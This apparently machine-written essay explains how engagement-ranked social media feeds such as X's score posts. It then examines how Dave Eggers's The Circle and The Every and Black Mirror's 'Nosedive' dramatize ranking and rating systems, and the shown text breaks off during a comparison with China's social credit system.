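# How film, television and fiction portray engagement-driven recommendation algorithms as characters

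## How an engagement-ranked feed works, and why it is hard to film

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products each person sees. On social media it produces the feed, the ordered stream of items that appears when someone opens Facebook, TikTok, YouTube or X. Most large platforms order the feed by predicted engagement, putting the posts each person seems most likely to act on at the top. Engagement is the industry's word for measured user actions such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares.

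Since about 2013, novelists, screenwriters and documentary makers have put this software, or something close to it, into their stories. Some have personified it, presenting it as a character with wishes and intentions. Critics object that portraying it as a villain misdescribes a process whose results nobody intends. Defenders answer that audiences wouldn't grasp the harm any other way. It is hard to weigh that dispute without knowing roughly what the software does. Outsiders can now know much more about it than when most of these works came out, because X (formerly Twitter) published the numbers behind its ranking in August 2026.

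### From a few thousand posts to a few dozen

No platform can score every post for every user, so the software first gathers candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others are posts from strangers that the software picks because they resemble things the user has responded to before.

Next, a statistical model estimates the probability that this person will like each candidate post, comment on it, share it and so on. Engineers have trained the model on records of what users did with earlier posts. The same post gets different estimates for different people, since one person may be likely to ignore it and another to answer it.

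A list of probabilities isn't yet an order. To get one, the software multiplies each probability by a weight, the number that sets how much one predicted action counts, and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \text{weight}_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Then it sorts the candidates by score, removes whatever the platform's rules exclude, and shows the top of the list. The app records how the person responds to each item, including scrolling past it. Later rounds of training use these records, so future predictions depend partly on how people responded to earlier feeds.

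Most of the trouble comes from the weights given to each kind of engagement. Suppose post A is a photo of a friend's new kitchen and post B is a complaint about a school closure. If the model predicts more likes for A and more comments and reshares for B, the weights determine which post ranks higher.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score with weights 1, 15, 30 | Score with all weights at 1 |
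|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.115 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.100 |

If a like is worth 1 point, a comment 15 and a reshare 30 (Facebook has used a points table of this general kind), A, the kitchen post, scores 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.40 and B, the complaint, scores 0.04 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.24. The complaint ranks first, with about three times the kitchen's score. If every weight is 1, the kitchen ranks first, by 0.115 to 0.100. Only the weights on comments and reshares differ between the two cases; the readers, posts and predictions are the same. The formula has no term for anger or truth, but if complaints happen to draw comments, a heavy weight on comments will raise their ranking.

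### What X has published

Twitter first released part of its recommendation code on March 31, 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes a standard engagement-prediction design, in which models trained on unreleased user data determined the order of tweets. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP, lists other gaps, including key parameters and model weights. Elon Musk's X released a rewritten system in January 2026 with similar omissions. Readers could tell that a block counted against a post and a reply counted for it, but not by how much, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* points out. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) saw little use in the release.

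*X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that X's engineers posted with their code on May 15, describes the design most clearly. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform for posts by strangers and then ranks both groups together. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from its sister company's Grok-1 model. The guide lists fifteen predicted actions, including likes, replies, reposts and time spent on a post, as well as hostile actions such as blocking or muting the author and reporting the post. Its scoring formula is the weighted sum given above, with negative weights on the hostile actions.

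X released the weights on August 13, in an update that made its public code ten to fifteen times larger, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch he thought people would be "fairly shocked" by what the company was releasing. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walk-through by someone who read the code with the help of AI, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, and −234 for a report.

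Divide 234 by 0.5 and you get 468, and a claim duly went around that one report cancels 468 likes. It is a nice specimen of a folk theory, an ordinary user's own account of how an algorithm works, and it is wrong. The weights don't multiply reports that people have filed. They multiply the predicted chance that this viewer will file one, which is usually tiny. With invented probabilities: a one-in-ten chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score, and a one-in-5,000 chance of a report takes away about 0.047. The big number is there largely because the event is rare. (Mass reporting might still hurt a post by other routes, such as moderation or later training, which the formula doesn't cover.)

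According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code then adjusts the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from strangers keep 75%. A separate rule can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, to give it a chance. Out of a few thousand candidates, fifty survive the ranking and thirty-five reach the screen. The other fifteen are spares to replace posts that a separate set of visibility rules will remove. The advertising software may then reorder the posts so that ads sit next to inoffensive material.

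These figures can change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, a creator who reads each release with an AI model's help, reports that the code from shortly after November 24 gives a like a value of 0.708 and a "not interested" tap a value of −55.72. He counts 31 scores, while the earlier walk-through listed about sixty predictions, though the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

Outsiders still can't use all this to work out why a particular person saw a particular post. *What's missing*, a short anonymous list, is a useful lead on what X left out. X has withheld the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, the instructions it gives to the AI that labels posts, the ads auction, and the method for assembling each user's history of actions. It has also put a dummy value of 9.99 in several places where a severity cutoff should be. X did publish a miniature trained model in May,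 and Coleman said outsiders could run the ranker themselves, so researchers can see how it works, but not with the model that ranks users' feeds.

The public code may not be the code that X runs. Commenters on Slashdot raised this doubt at once. *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, reports that Musk had promised in July to bring in outside reviewers to check whether the two match. The doubt is reasonable, because when Mick examined a new rule that strips some posts of credit for replies, he found every part of it switched on except the last switch, which X had left out of the public code. He bets that the switch is on, but he can't check.

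### Who contributes what

For anyone assigning blame, in a courtroom or a screenplay, it matters which parts of this process a person decided.

People choose a system's objective, the quantity that engineers build it to maximize. On a feed like X's, the objective is in effect the weighted sum, so choosing the weights is choosing what the feed is for. Mick's record of the "not interested" weight gives a rare view of those choices. The weight was −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, and then went to −53.07 and −55.72. The first two changes each increased its magnitude by exactly ten percent, which looks like a person adjusting it by hand, though the code doesn't show who changed it or why.

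People also set the limits. The discount on an author's third post reflects somebody's judgment about what makes a feed dull. A filter in the August code keeps certain posts out of recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections, and the programmer pasted the relevant statute into a comment above it. Users can also make these choices instead of the company. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta present MySky, a feed for the Bluesky network whose ranking each user can inspect and change.

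The model makes the predictions, without anyone exercising judgment in the ordinary sense. *X just open sourced its algorithm* reports that the older Twitter system had hundreds of signals that engineers had designed by hand. X's engineers write that they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and rely on the transformer to infer relevance from what each user has liked, replied to and shared. If a sixteen-year-old girl's feed fills up with dieting videos, probably no engineer wrote a rule to put them there. The model's settings came from training on millions of people's behavior, some of them with histories like hers, and a printout of those settings would contain no line about dieting or about girls. The engineers are still responsible for building and releasing a system that works this way, but they never made the particular decision that a viewer might want to blame them for.

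Users and creators also shape the feed. Every tap influences what it shows, including an angry reply to a post the person wishes they hadn't seen. Creators study which posts do well and make more like them. Two weeks after X published its weights, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained to musicians and marketers how native video, reply chains and link penalties would affect their promotion. Mick's thread ends with long lists of what raises or lowers a post's ranking.

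X's staff adapted in turn. On November 19 they added labels, at first switched off, for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. The code also refers to a check for "copy link bait". A copied link carries a weight of 20, so some creators had probably started asking their followers to copy links to their posts.

When a feed like this makes people miserable, the harm is often diffuse, meaning that nobody intended it and it arises from the actions of many people and systems. Calling the harm diffuse shouldn't excuse a company that learns of it and leaves the weights unchanged, because that is also a decision.

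### Proxies and A/B tests

Most feeds run on engagement, such as clicks and replies. Engagement is a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, in this case whether the user benefits. No platform measures whether an evening of scrolling did someone good. Engagement is a reasonable proxy because people tend to click on things that interest them, and a feed that ignored their behavior would be mostly noise. The problem is that replies sent in delight and replies sent in disgust both count as engagement.

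*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026), by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, shows that engagement can be a poor proxy for what users value. The researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, using a standard scale of nineteen, including humility and hedonism. They then used the same scale to score posts from each person's algorithmic For You feed and from the feed of accounts that person had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a person's stated values. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers' explanation is that people engage more with posts they disagree with, and the platform treats that engagement as a sign that they want more.

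The values people report in a survey are also a proxy, and probably a flattering one. Some of those 715 people may be glad to run into opinions they dislike, and Michael Bernstein, the senior author, doesn't want feeds that show users only opinions they agree with. The study does establish a gap between what people engage with and what they say they value, which an engagement-ranked feed treats as the same thing. The paper's title attributes part of that gap to the users themselves.

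Companies choose between versions of a feed by running A/B tests. They split users at random into two groups, give one group the current ranking and the other a changed one, and compare what the groups do. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large enough difference in behavior must come from the change. Suppose engineers cut the weight on comments from 15 to 5 for 1% of users. After two weeks, those users have spent 1% less time in the app, and slightly more of them say in a pop-up survey that their feed is worthwhile. Whether the change succeeded depends on the company's goals. A company that has told its teams to raise time spent will keep the old weight, while one that cares more about the survey will ship the new one. A long series of tests judged on time spent can gradually push a feed toward making people angrier, even if nobody argues for that. Short tests are also likely to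 miss harms that take a year to appear.

X's public code shows little of this. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a mechanism that sorts each pairing of a post and a viewer into one of a hundred fixed buckets, so that engineers can hold back a chosen percentage and compare. In the published code, that percentage is set to zero. The repository does not show which experiments X runs or which results it counts as successes. That information would tell an outsider more about the company's intentions than any single weight.

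### No face, no place, no moment

A screenwriter who wants to show a teenager being sent a video that hurts her has no obvious person to put in the scene. The engineer who decided how much replies count in the ranking did so months ago, for hundreds of millions of people, and has never heard of her. The manager who approved the change was looking at an average. The man who made the video chose his opening line because lines like that get replies. The system predicted her response from what she watched last week and what many strangers watched before her.

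Ranking is hard to film partly because it happens so quickly. A server scores the posts before the user has finished pulling down to refresh. On X, it may not even score them again, because the August code keeps a batch of scored posts for three minutes and can reuse it. Phoenix scores each candidate post without reference to the others, so there is no contest to show. The available locations are server racks and an office where people look at charts. Any damage tends to build up over hundreds of sessions, most of which would look on screen like a girl holding a phone.

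Drama generally needs a character who wants something, and philosophers dispute whether a recommender system can want anything. Writers and directors have found three ways around this problem.

One way to film an algorithm is to personify it. In *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a documentary with acted scenes, one actor plays three men in a control room who represent the algorithm and choose what a teenage boy will see next. This gives the film a face, a place and a moment to show, but it also gives the algorithm intentions that ranking code does not have.

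Another approach is to make a company the culprit. In Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle* (2013), the people who run a giant internet firm believe in what they are building and say so at length. This kind of story shows the choices people make, especially the choice of objective, but has less room for software behavior that its makers didn't choose.

The last approach is to have no villain. In "Nosedive" (2016), an episode of the anthology series *Black Mirror*, people rate one another out of five after every encounter, and one woman's rating collapses over a few days because everyone she meets does what the ratings reward.

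## 2013 to 2021: The Circle and The Every blame a company and its customers

Dave Eggers published *The Circle* in October 2013. Its heroine, Mae Holland, is in her twenties and stuck working at her hometown's gas and energy utility. Her college friend Annie then gets her a job at the Circle, a California company that has already absorbed Facebook, Twitter and Google. The company's main product, TruYou, gives each user a single account and identity for everything they do online, including paying.

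In the novel, Eggers focuses on how a company gets people to produce the engagement that recommendation software runs on, and writes very little about how that software orders a feed. Mae suits this subject because she is both an employee and a user. The Circle expects her to post, and her managers can see how much she does.

### Mae's numbers

Mae starts in Customer Experience, where she answers queries and gets a score out of 100 for her replies, much as she would in any call center. She tries hard, scores well, and feels she is good at her job.

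Mae's next number, the Participation Rank or PartiRank, has little to do with her job. It ranks employees by how active they are in the company's social life, counting "zings" (the Circle's version of tweets), photos and attendance at events, as Rana (2021) explains in *Normalizing Surveillance in Dave Eggers’ The Circle*. The events are supposedly optional, and Mae lets her rank slide. Two colleagues, Denise and Josiah, then call her in because she has posted nothing about her father's latest medical episode and went kayaking one Sunday without telling anyone online. They treat this as a worry about her welfare. *‘You Willingly Tie Yourself to These Leashes’* (Hobbs, 2017) notes that they ask whether she keeps quiet because she fears her opinions aren't valid.

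Mae is disgusted with herself rather than angry with them, because the company's health plan now pays her father's large medical bills and she thinks she has been coasting. At six that evening she sits down to repair her rank, in a passage that HTMLGiant's *25 Points*, a review in numbered paragraphs, quotes at length. Four zings, 32 comments and 88 "smiles" bring her to 7,288th place within an hour. She joins 11 discussion groups and signs up for 67 new feeds, which brings her to 6,872. By 10:16 she has reached 5,342. Other users then repeat one of her zings 2,904 times, and she jumps to 3,887.

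Eggers gives the number of comments but says almost nothing about their content. PartiRank is a proxy for belonging to a community, but Mae improves hers by spending the evening alone at a screen. She later reaches the top 2,000, an elite known as the T2K, and often sleeps in the company dormitory.

Mae then gets two sales figures, Conversion Rate and Retail Raw, which track the purchases that follow from her recommendations. Her colleague Gina explains that advertisers support the Circle and that it wouldn't exist without actual sales. Mae had been recommending things to look sociable, but now she can see what her taste is worth in sales, and she loves it. By now she has six screens on her desk and a running count of nearly everything, including her heart rate, and Hobbs notes that the figures calm her.

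The last step replaces numbers with an audience. One of the company's cheap SeeChange cameras catches Mae taking a kayak out at night without permission. Eamon Bailey, one of the founders, discusses the incident with her and asks how people would behave if they always felt watched. She later presents three slogans on stage: secrets are lies, sharing is caring, privacy is theft. She then "goes transparent", wearing a lens around her neck that broadcasts her day to millions. She may switch it off in the bathroom for at most two minutes, according to Fortune's *Fictional fears of an all powerful tech giant* (2013). With so many people watching, she gives up food and drink she considers bad for her and describes this as liberation.

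Fortune also describes a colleague who insists that Mae rate him after sex, and she keeps giving him 100 to be kind. The HTMLGiant reviewer complains that perfect scores mean nothing, which makes Mae's hunger for them unconvincing. But people do chase scores that carry no information if they get called in to discuss anything less than perfect.

### Who is guilty

Three men run the Circle, and Eggers doesn't blame them equally. Tom Stenton, the chief executive, enjoys his money and crushes the company's enemies. Bailey seems to believe sincerely that constant visibility would make people perfect. The third, Ty Gospodinov, invented TruYou because he wanted the internet to be simpler and more transparent, as Margaret Atwood tells it in The New York Review of Books. Bailey and Stenton then found ways to make money from it. Ty now slips around the campus under a false name, Kalden, and begs Mae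 to help him stop what he started. (*Black Mirror* later gave two episodes to makers who have lost control in this way.)

Mae pretends to agree and turns him in. Her former boyfriend Mercer, the book's main dissenter, has already said of people like her, "There are no oppressors. No one's forcing you to do this." Rana makes a similar point by comparing Mae with Winston Smith in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whom the state has to force to love Big Brother.

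Mercer is only partly right, because if Mae leaves, her father loses his insurance. In a 2015 interview that Hobbs quotes, Eggers described Mae as a willfully blind everyman without much skepticism, and said that people like her discount warning signs because they're grateful for things like health coverage. Hobbs goes further, arguing that Mae has learned to see herself as a small business whose value must keep rising, so she experiences the company's demands as her own ambition. That seems the best explanation of why the scores work on her, though it doesn't excuse what she does with them. To show off a program for finding fugitives, she has her audience hunt down Mercer, who is in hiding. Drones chase his truck and he drives off a bridge. Mae decides afterwards that he could have been saved if he had let people know his mind.

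The Circle ends with Mae beside her friend Annie, who collapsed into a coma after one of the company's products revealed her family's past. Mae looks at her and thinks that the world deserves to know what is going on in Annie's head.

James Ponsoldt's 2017 film, which he wrote with Eggers, ends differently. Mae (Emma Watson) hesitates to go after Mercer, but Bailey (Tom Hanks) presses her to because the crowd demands it. After Mercer's death, she works with Ty. She calls Bailey and Stenton onstage, invites them to go transparent too, and announces that Ty has made their email accounts public. Stenton walks off, and somebody cuts the power.

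This shifts much of the blame upward. The executives are now guilty of hypocrisy, because they exempted themselves from the transparency they sold to everyone else, and Mae exposes them. In the novel, Bailey is frightening because he sincerely believes in transparency. Mae still bears some blame in the film, since she goes on preaching transparency and in the last scene contentedly paddles her kayak under two drones. Still, a viewer could reasonably conclude that the Circle needed better bosses. Shortly before the release, Eggers said in McSweeney's *A Short Interview with Dave Eggers About the New Film The Circle* that the story was about abuse of power, and compared it to *All the President's Men*. That describes the film better than the novel, in which Mae and millions of others give the company its power. Few critics liked the film, which has a 15% approval rating on Rotten Tomatoes.

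### Products that nobody refuses

In *The Every* (2021) the Circle has bought an online retailer nicknamed "the jungle", plainly Amazon, and Mae runs the combined company. Delaney Wells, a former forest ranger, takes a job there to destroy it. She plans to propose products so repellent that the public will revolt. Eggers told Segal, in *Dave Eggers on Writing About the Absurdities of Mass Surveillance*, that the book began with Delaney's question of whether any idea is bad enough to make users say "enough", and that the answer is no.

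Delaney's first attempt is an app that judges whether a friend is being truthful. Her housemate, Wes, builds the prototype for her job interview. She expects the app to disgust people, but they are delighted that they no longer have to guess. A colleague later uses the same app to interrogate Delaney, and she can't hide why she joined the company.

Another of her apps tells diners whether they enjoyed the food they have just eaten. In Quartz's *Dave Eggers’ The Every imagines a Facebook Amazon monopoly*, Eggers explains the idea with the example of someone who loves a ballet, sees that it scored 74 out of 100, decides it can't have been very good and adjusts the memory to fit. On this account, people start by using the score as a measure of enjoyment and end up trusting it over their own experience. Another app applies the same idea to a ranking by rating users' orgasms and comparing them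 with those of friends and neighbors.

The company's own products are not much milder. Laguarta-Bueno's *Surveillance Capitalism and the Normalization of Digital Surveillance* describes OwnSelf, an app loved by advertisers that organizes a user's day around their goals and tells them how many minutes of laughter they should get. TruVoice listens to people talk, awards points for "Level-4 words" and deducts points for anything offensive or off-putting. Users sign up even though they can see exactly what these products measure.

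Readers have disagreed about whether *The Every* mainly blames the company or its customers. The interviewer for Alta Journal thinks the target is less the technology than the need that makes people want such apps. SF Encyclopedia's *Eggers, Dave* emphasizes the company, and takes its ultimate goal to be control over its users, with profit from their data second. The plot supports both readings. The public welcomes everything Delaney suggests, her housemate stops wanting to fight the company, and even the anti-monopoly professor who taught her takes a job there. On a hike in Idaho, Delaney proposes combining all the company's metrics into one public score for each person's worth, close to the premise of "Nosedive" (2016). Mae, the chief executive, pushes her off a cliff and goes home to present the next big idea. This ending feels like a retreat because it shifts the blame to Mae after hundreds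 of pages in which customers do most of the damage.

### Objections and replies

Eggers deliberately learned little about how such companies work. In *A Brief Q&A with Dave Eggers About The Circle*, published by McSweeney's, the house he founded, he said he had never visited a tech campus, interviewed any employees or read any books about the companies. He wanted to avoid copying any real firm. Kate Losse, a former Facebook employee, accused him of copying her memoir, *The Boy Kings*, but he said he hadn't read it. For *The Every* he read some books on technology ethics, such as Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, but again nothing on how actual companies work.

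*Genre in the Mainstream* (2013) called *The Circle* "a lead balloon" as a novel about the tech industry and said it keeps slipping into complaints that things used to be better. Eggers had said that the book was less about technology than about what it does to people's sense of humanity and balance. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell found that focus useful, since lawyers and policymakers struggle to foresee the social effects of new technology. Eggers's defense works for the cameras, because readers can understand what being watched does to Mae without knowing how a lens works. It works less well for ranking and prediction, where the harm depends on how the system operates.

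Many reviewers also found the characters flat. The Point's review, *The Circle*, complains that the staff are so credulous that it's hard to see how their company became popular. Atwood answers that the book is a Menippean satire, an old form that attacks faulty ideas more than faulty people, and that readers shouldn't expect characters like Chekhov's. Susannah Luthi, in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Circle by Dave Eggers*, grants that the plot is too easy and the characters hard to tell apart, but argues that these qualities make the book succeed as commentary.

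The HTMLGiant reviewer disliked the characters in *The Circle* but may have unintentionally identified the book's main strength. The reviewer wrote that the lists of zings and smiles should have been frightening but instead produced the same breathless compulsion as staying up too late online. This is one reader's reaction, and perhaps an unusual one, but it suggests that Eggers reproduced the pull of a participation score on the page, which most warnings about such scores don't do.

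Real products also kept matching what Eggers invented for his satire. He told Quartz that while writing *The Circle* he would invent something creepy and then read about the real thing the next day. He said this had happened with "100%" of that book and perhaps fifty times with *The Every*. This dates the gadgets, but it also supports Delaney's side of the argument, since the real public accepted many of them too. Laguarta-Bueno defends a different weakness, the sequel's failure to offer any way out, arguing that it leaves readers uneasy and may move them to act. She infers this from Eggers's technique and cites no evidence that any readers acted.

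### What a company can and can't stand for

These novels are strongest on incentives and workplace manners. Gina's speech about advertisers explains why the Circle wants Mae posting at ten at night, and the meeting about the kayak shows how a firm can enforce that without giving an order. Eggers heard about a similar incentive from a thoughtful engineering student who wanted to join one of the big companies. The student said that nobody would hire him for suggesting fewer users or less of their time, so he needed ideas for "going further". Ownership also matters to the plot. When a senator investigates the Circle as a monopoly, Mae can't see why anyone would punish success, and by the second book there is almost nowhere else to work or shop. In *Meet the New Boss*, McKenna (2023) reads this as part of a wider shift in dystopian fiction from fear of governments to fear of media monopolies.

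The books mostly leave out software that finds its own way to raise a number. Everything that changes Mae reaches her through a person who talks to her or a number she can read on a screen. On a real feed, users never see the scores that rank posts, and a complaint about a school can rise above a photo of a kitchen without anyone having wanted it to. Eggers told Segal that people in tech spend 80 or 90 percent of the day on screens, which is hard to dramatize, so he reversed the proportion and wrote mainly about the conversations. As a result, almost every pressure in the books comes from somebody's opinion. The film's ending depends on people being the source of the pressure, because exposing Bailey and Stenton can look like a victory only if they are the problem. Unless their successors changed what the company's software rewards, it would carry on as before.

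*The Every* has one small exception, in a department that scans people's treasured belongings and then burns them. Motion sensors measure how fast the staff work, and software adjusts the expected pace to match. One quick worker would raise the standard for everybody, without a manager demanding it. The staff work this out and agree to go slowly. They can do this because they share a room and know what the sensors measure. The users of a feed have neither advantage, though their behavior also trains the system that acts on them.

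## 2016: Nosedive shows a rating system that harms people without a villain

Netflix released "Nosedive" on October 21, 2016, as the first episode of the third series of Charlie Brooker's *Black Mirror*. It has no counterpart to Bailey or Stenton, and no character on screen runs a large organization. The people who set the pace for one another are strangers in elevators and coffee shops, so they can't agree to go slowly, as the staff in *The Every* do. Anyone who eased off would face the consequences alone.

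### One number for everything

After every encounter, people rate each other from one to five stars by pointing their phones. Eye implants display everyone's current score, even a stranger's. Lacie Pound (Bryce Dallas Howard), an office worker, has a respectable 4.2. People at 4.5 and above are "primes". A person whose score falls below the mid-2s can lose a job or friends, according to Slate's *Black Mirror's Stars and Writers* (2016).

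Most of the episode's cruelty comes from the rating cutoffs. Lacie's colleague Chester breaks up with his partner, their friends take the partner's side, and soon his score is too low to open the office door, according to TV Tropes' *Black Mirror* page. A man rated 4.3 loses a place in a cancer treatment to someone rated 4.4.

Lacie's lease is running out, and she wants an apartment in Pelican Cove, which gives a discount to anyone rated 4.5. The sales display includes a hologram of her in the kitchen with a handsome man. A consultant tells her that she would probably reach 4.5 on her own in about eighteen months, which is too slow. Many of her five-star ratings come from service workers she gives five stars in return. Mockingbird's *When Your Popularity Arc Takes a Nosedive* (2016) quotes the consultant's advice that she needs "upvotes from quality people". Nobody in the episode explains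 how scores are calculated, but his advice makes most sense if ratings from high scorers count for more.

### Sixty fives, or twenty

Suppose that the score is a plain average and Lacie has had 100 ratings. At 4.2 they add up to 420 stars. If she then collects *n* fives and nothing else, she reaches her target when

$$\frac{420 + 5n}{100 + n} = 4.5$$

which gives *n* = 60. If each new rater is a prime whose rating counts triple, 20 will do. A barista's five lifts her from 4.200 to 4.208, and a prime's lifts her to 4.223. Lacie has no need to be a snob to start avoiding baristas.

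Some real systems also make a person's score depend on who vouches for them. In *RepuLink* (2026), a design for online reputation, participants rate their dealings with one another from −5 to +5 and can separately endorse people they trust. An endorsement counts for more when it comes from someone with a good reputation. This is reasonable, since otherwise a group of people with no reputation could vote one another to the top, but it also gives everyone a reason to court people who already have high scores.

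Lacie posts a photo of Mr. Rags, a doll she made as a child with her friend Naomi. Naomi bullied her but is now rated 4.8. Naomi gives the photo five stars, then calls and asks Lacie to be maid of honor at her wedding, which will have hundreds of guests, all rated 4.7 or above. Lacie puts down a nonrefundable deposit on the apartment and practices her speech, including crying at the right moment.

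Naomi has her own reasons, and later admits that having a maid of honor rated 4.2 would appeal to the guests. She also has more to lose from an unreliable friend, because a bad rating is harder to offset when your average is high. Someone at 4.2 needs four five-star ratings to cancel a one-star rating, while someone at 4.5 needs seven and someone at 4.8 needs nineteen.

The app presumably gives old ratings less weight rather than taking a plain average, because scores in the episode move within hours. With a plain average, someone who received twenty ratings a day would have 7,300 after a year and would need more than 4,000 fives to get from 4.2 to 4.5.

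### How the fall feeds itself

Lacie's trouble starts when she quarrels with her brother Ryan, who is content with his 3.7 rating and appalled by her rehearsed tear. They give each other one star. On her way out she bumps into a woman and spills her drink, then annoys a taxi driver. By the time she reaches the airport, her rating is down to 4.183. The airline cancels her flight, and the next one has seats only for people rated 4.2 or above.

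She swears at the agent. The people in line behind her mark her down, and airport security takes a point off her score for 24 hours and puts her on "double damage", which doubles the effect of bad ratings. Her score is then about 3.1, according to Reactor's *Trying Too Hard* (2016). With that score, she can rent only an old electric car, and the charging station doesn't have the right adapter for it. When she tries to hitchhike, drivers see her score and lower it, some without stopping, and it falls to 2.6.

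The drivers base their ratings of Lacie on the score she already has. If each stranger gives her half a star less than that score, every new rating lowers her average until it reaches the bottom of the scale. Ratings based only on her manners would instead return her average to where it was before her bad luck. A low score also takes away her chances to raise it. Without the flight, Lacie will miss the rehearsal dinner, and Naomi tells her to stay away after hearing that her score is 2.6.

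A truck driver named Susan, who has a score of 1.4, gives Lacie a lift and some whiskey. Lacie gets into the reception covered in mud, takes the microphone, tells the guests what Naomi did to her as a teenager, and threatens to behead Mr. Rags. The guests' high scores give their low ratings more weight. If their ratings count triple, each one-star rating counts six times while Lacie is on double damage. Her score ends up below one, which is lower than any average of ratings between one and five, so it must still reflect the point that airport security deducted.

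Police lock her up and remove her implants. She and the man in the opposite cell no longer have scores to protect, so they shout inventive insults at each other and thoroughly enjoy it.

### Where it came from

Brooker and his producer, Annabel Jones, first pitched the idea as a comic film about a high-status person with 24 hours to lower their ranking. Jones says in Huck's *The creators of Black Mirror want you to stop worrying* that when Uber appeared, they thought they had missed their chance. After the series moved to Netflix, Brooker wrote an outline and gave it to the comedy writers Michael Schur and Rashida Jones, who each wrote half the script. They changed the main character from someone playing the system into someone who needs people to like her. Director Joe Wright dressed nearly everyone in pastels, and composer Max Richter worked the chimes of the rating app into his score.

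Brooker told Slate that technology isn't usually the villain in his stories. He compared it to a new limb that people haven't learned to use politely yet. Rashida Jones thought the episode was partly about how "women are taught to be liked, and men are taught to be powerful", an idea she took from the Facebook executive Sheryl Sandberg. She described apologizing profusely to a cab driver for giving him the wrong address, until a friend pointed out that she was paying him. Schur agreed that the story would be very different with a male lead.

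Brooker also complained that people online rate everything as brilliant or awful, and said he missed "meh". The characters mostly rate this way too. If they gave only ones and fives, Lacie's 4.2 would mean that one person in five had given her a one, and even Naomi would have a one from one person in twenty.

*Nosedive* reminded several reviewers of a 2014 episode of the sitcom *Community*, in which college students rate each other out of five on an app called MeowMeowBeenz. Students rated four or five take over and banish those rated one. Brooker said he hadn't known about the episode. He did see advertising for Peeple, a real app announced in 2015 as a Yelp for people, and at first thought it was promoting a comedy show.

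An outcry led Peeple's makers to withdraw. Months later they released a version without stars that let users reject bad reviews, as Tasha Robinson recounts in The Verge's *Black Mirror’s third season opens with a vicious take on social media* (2016). She argues that this makes Lacie's world less likely. In this case the public did say "enough", as Eggers's Delaney hopes it will.

People have accepted milder rating systems in real life. On Odnoklassniki, a Russian social network with 148 million users, members graded one another's photos from 1 to "5+", but only the photo's owner and the grader could see the grade. *Peer Ratings in Massive Online Social Networks* (2014) reports a test of how members responded to attention from a profile. Members most often visited the profile in return, and the second most common response was to grade back. Lacie and her barista also trade ratings, but Lacie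 is doing it to get an apartment, which Odnoklassniki's members were not.

### Why a real 4.2 is a bad score

Lacie's starting rating would be low on Airbnb, where almost 95% of hosts average between 4.5 and 5, according to research summarized in *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024). On the freelancing site oDesk, average ratings rose by a full star in seven years. Nearly 90% of Uber trips in Chicago in early 2017 got five stars, a figure quoted in *Reputation dependent pricing strategy* (2021). Economists call this rating inflation.

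Part of the cause is fear on both sides. Raters know that a four-star rating can lose a driver work, and they worry about what the other party will say about them. *Review Text as a Leading Indicator of Displayed Reputation* (2025) describes an experiment in which Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz tested this by hiding each review until both parties had written one. Retaliation, mutual flattery and ratings all fell.

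Changing the questions also helps, at least for a while. On an online labor market, clients gave more varied ratings when the options used phrases such as "the best I have ever hired". Average ratings on the new questions stayed steady over the 90 days after launch, but *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) found that frequent raters still gave higher ratings over time, perhaps a full point higher by their 100th.

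The characters in "Nosedive" have stronger reasons to rate generously than any Airbnb guest, since nearly everyone can see and punish everyone else. Their scores should therefore be bunched near the top, and Pelican Cove would have to require something like a 4.95. The app may prevent this by giving more weight to ratings from people with high scores. If Lacie's ratings don't count for much, a prime can mark her down without worrying about revenge, and one acquaintance, Bethany, does give her three stars for being too nice. This is a guess, but it would explain why characters mostly flatter people rated above them and mostly punish people rated below them.

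An Uber or Lyft driver could easily believe that Lacie would lose her seat over 0.017 of a star, even though ratings on those apps are inflated. When nearly everyone has a five, anything lower stands out and can put a driver at risk of losing access to the app.

### The comparison with China

Many journalists compared the episode with China's social credit system, which Huck says "closely emulates" the episode's practice of ranking everyone. China has no government computer that gives each citizen one score, although the system is usually pictured that way. China's State Council published a plan in 2014 for a far-reaching system by 2020, but Brookings' *China’s Orwellian Social Credit Score Isn’t Real* explains that "social credit" essentially means meeting one's legal obligations. *China’s social credit score*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes a fragmented system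 that uses little digital technology and deals mainly with businesses.

Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* divides the system into four kinds of scheme: blacklists for serious legal violations, a government-run financial credit register, commercial scores from technology firms, and city programs that reward and punish behavior. Only 19 of about 330 cities run the last kind.

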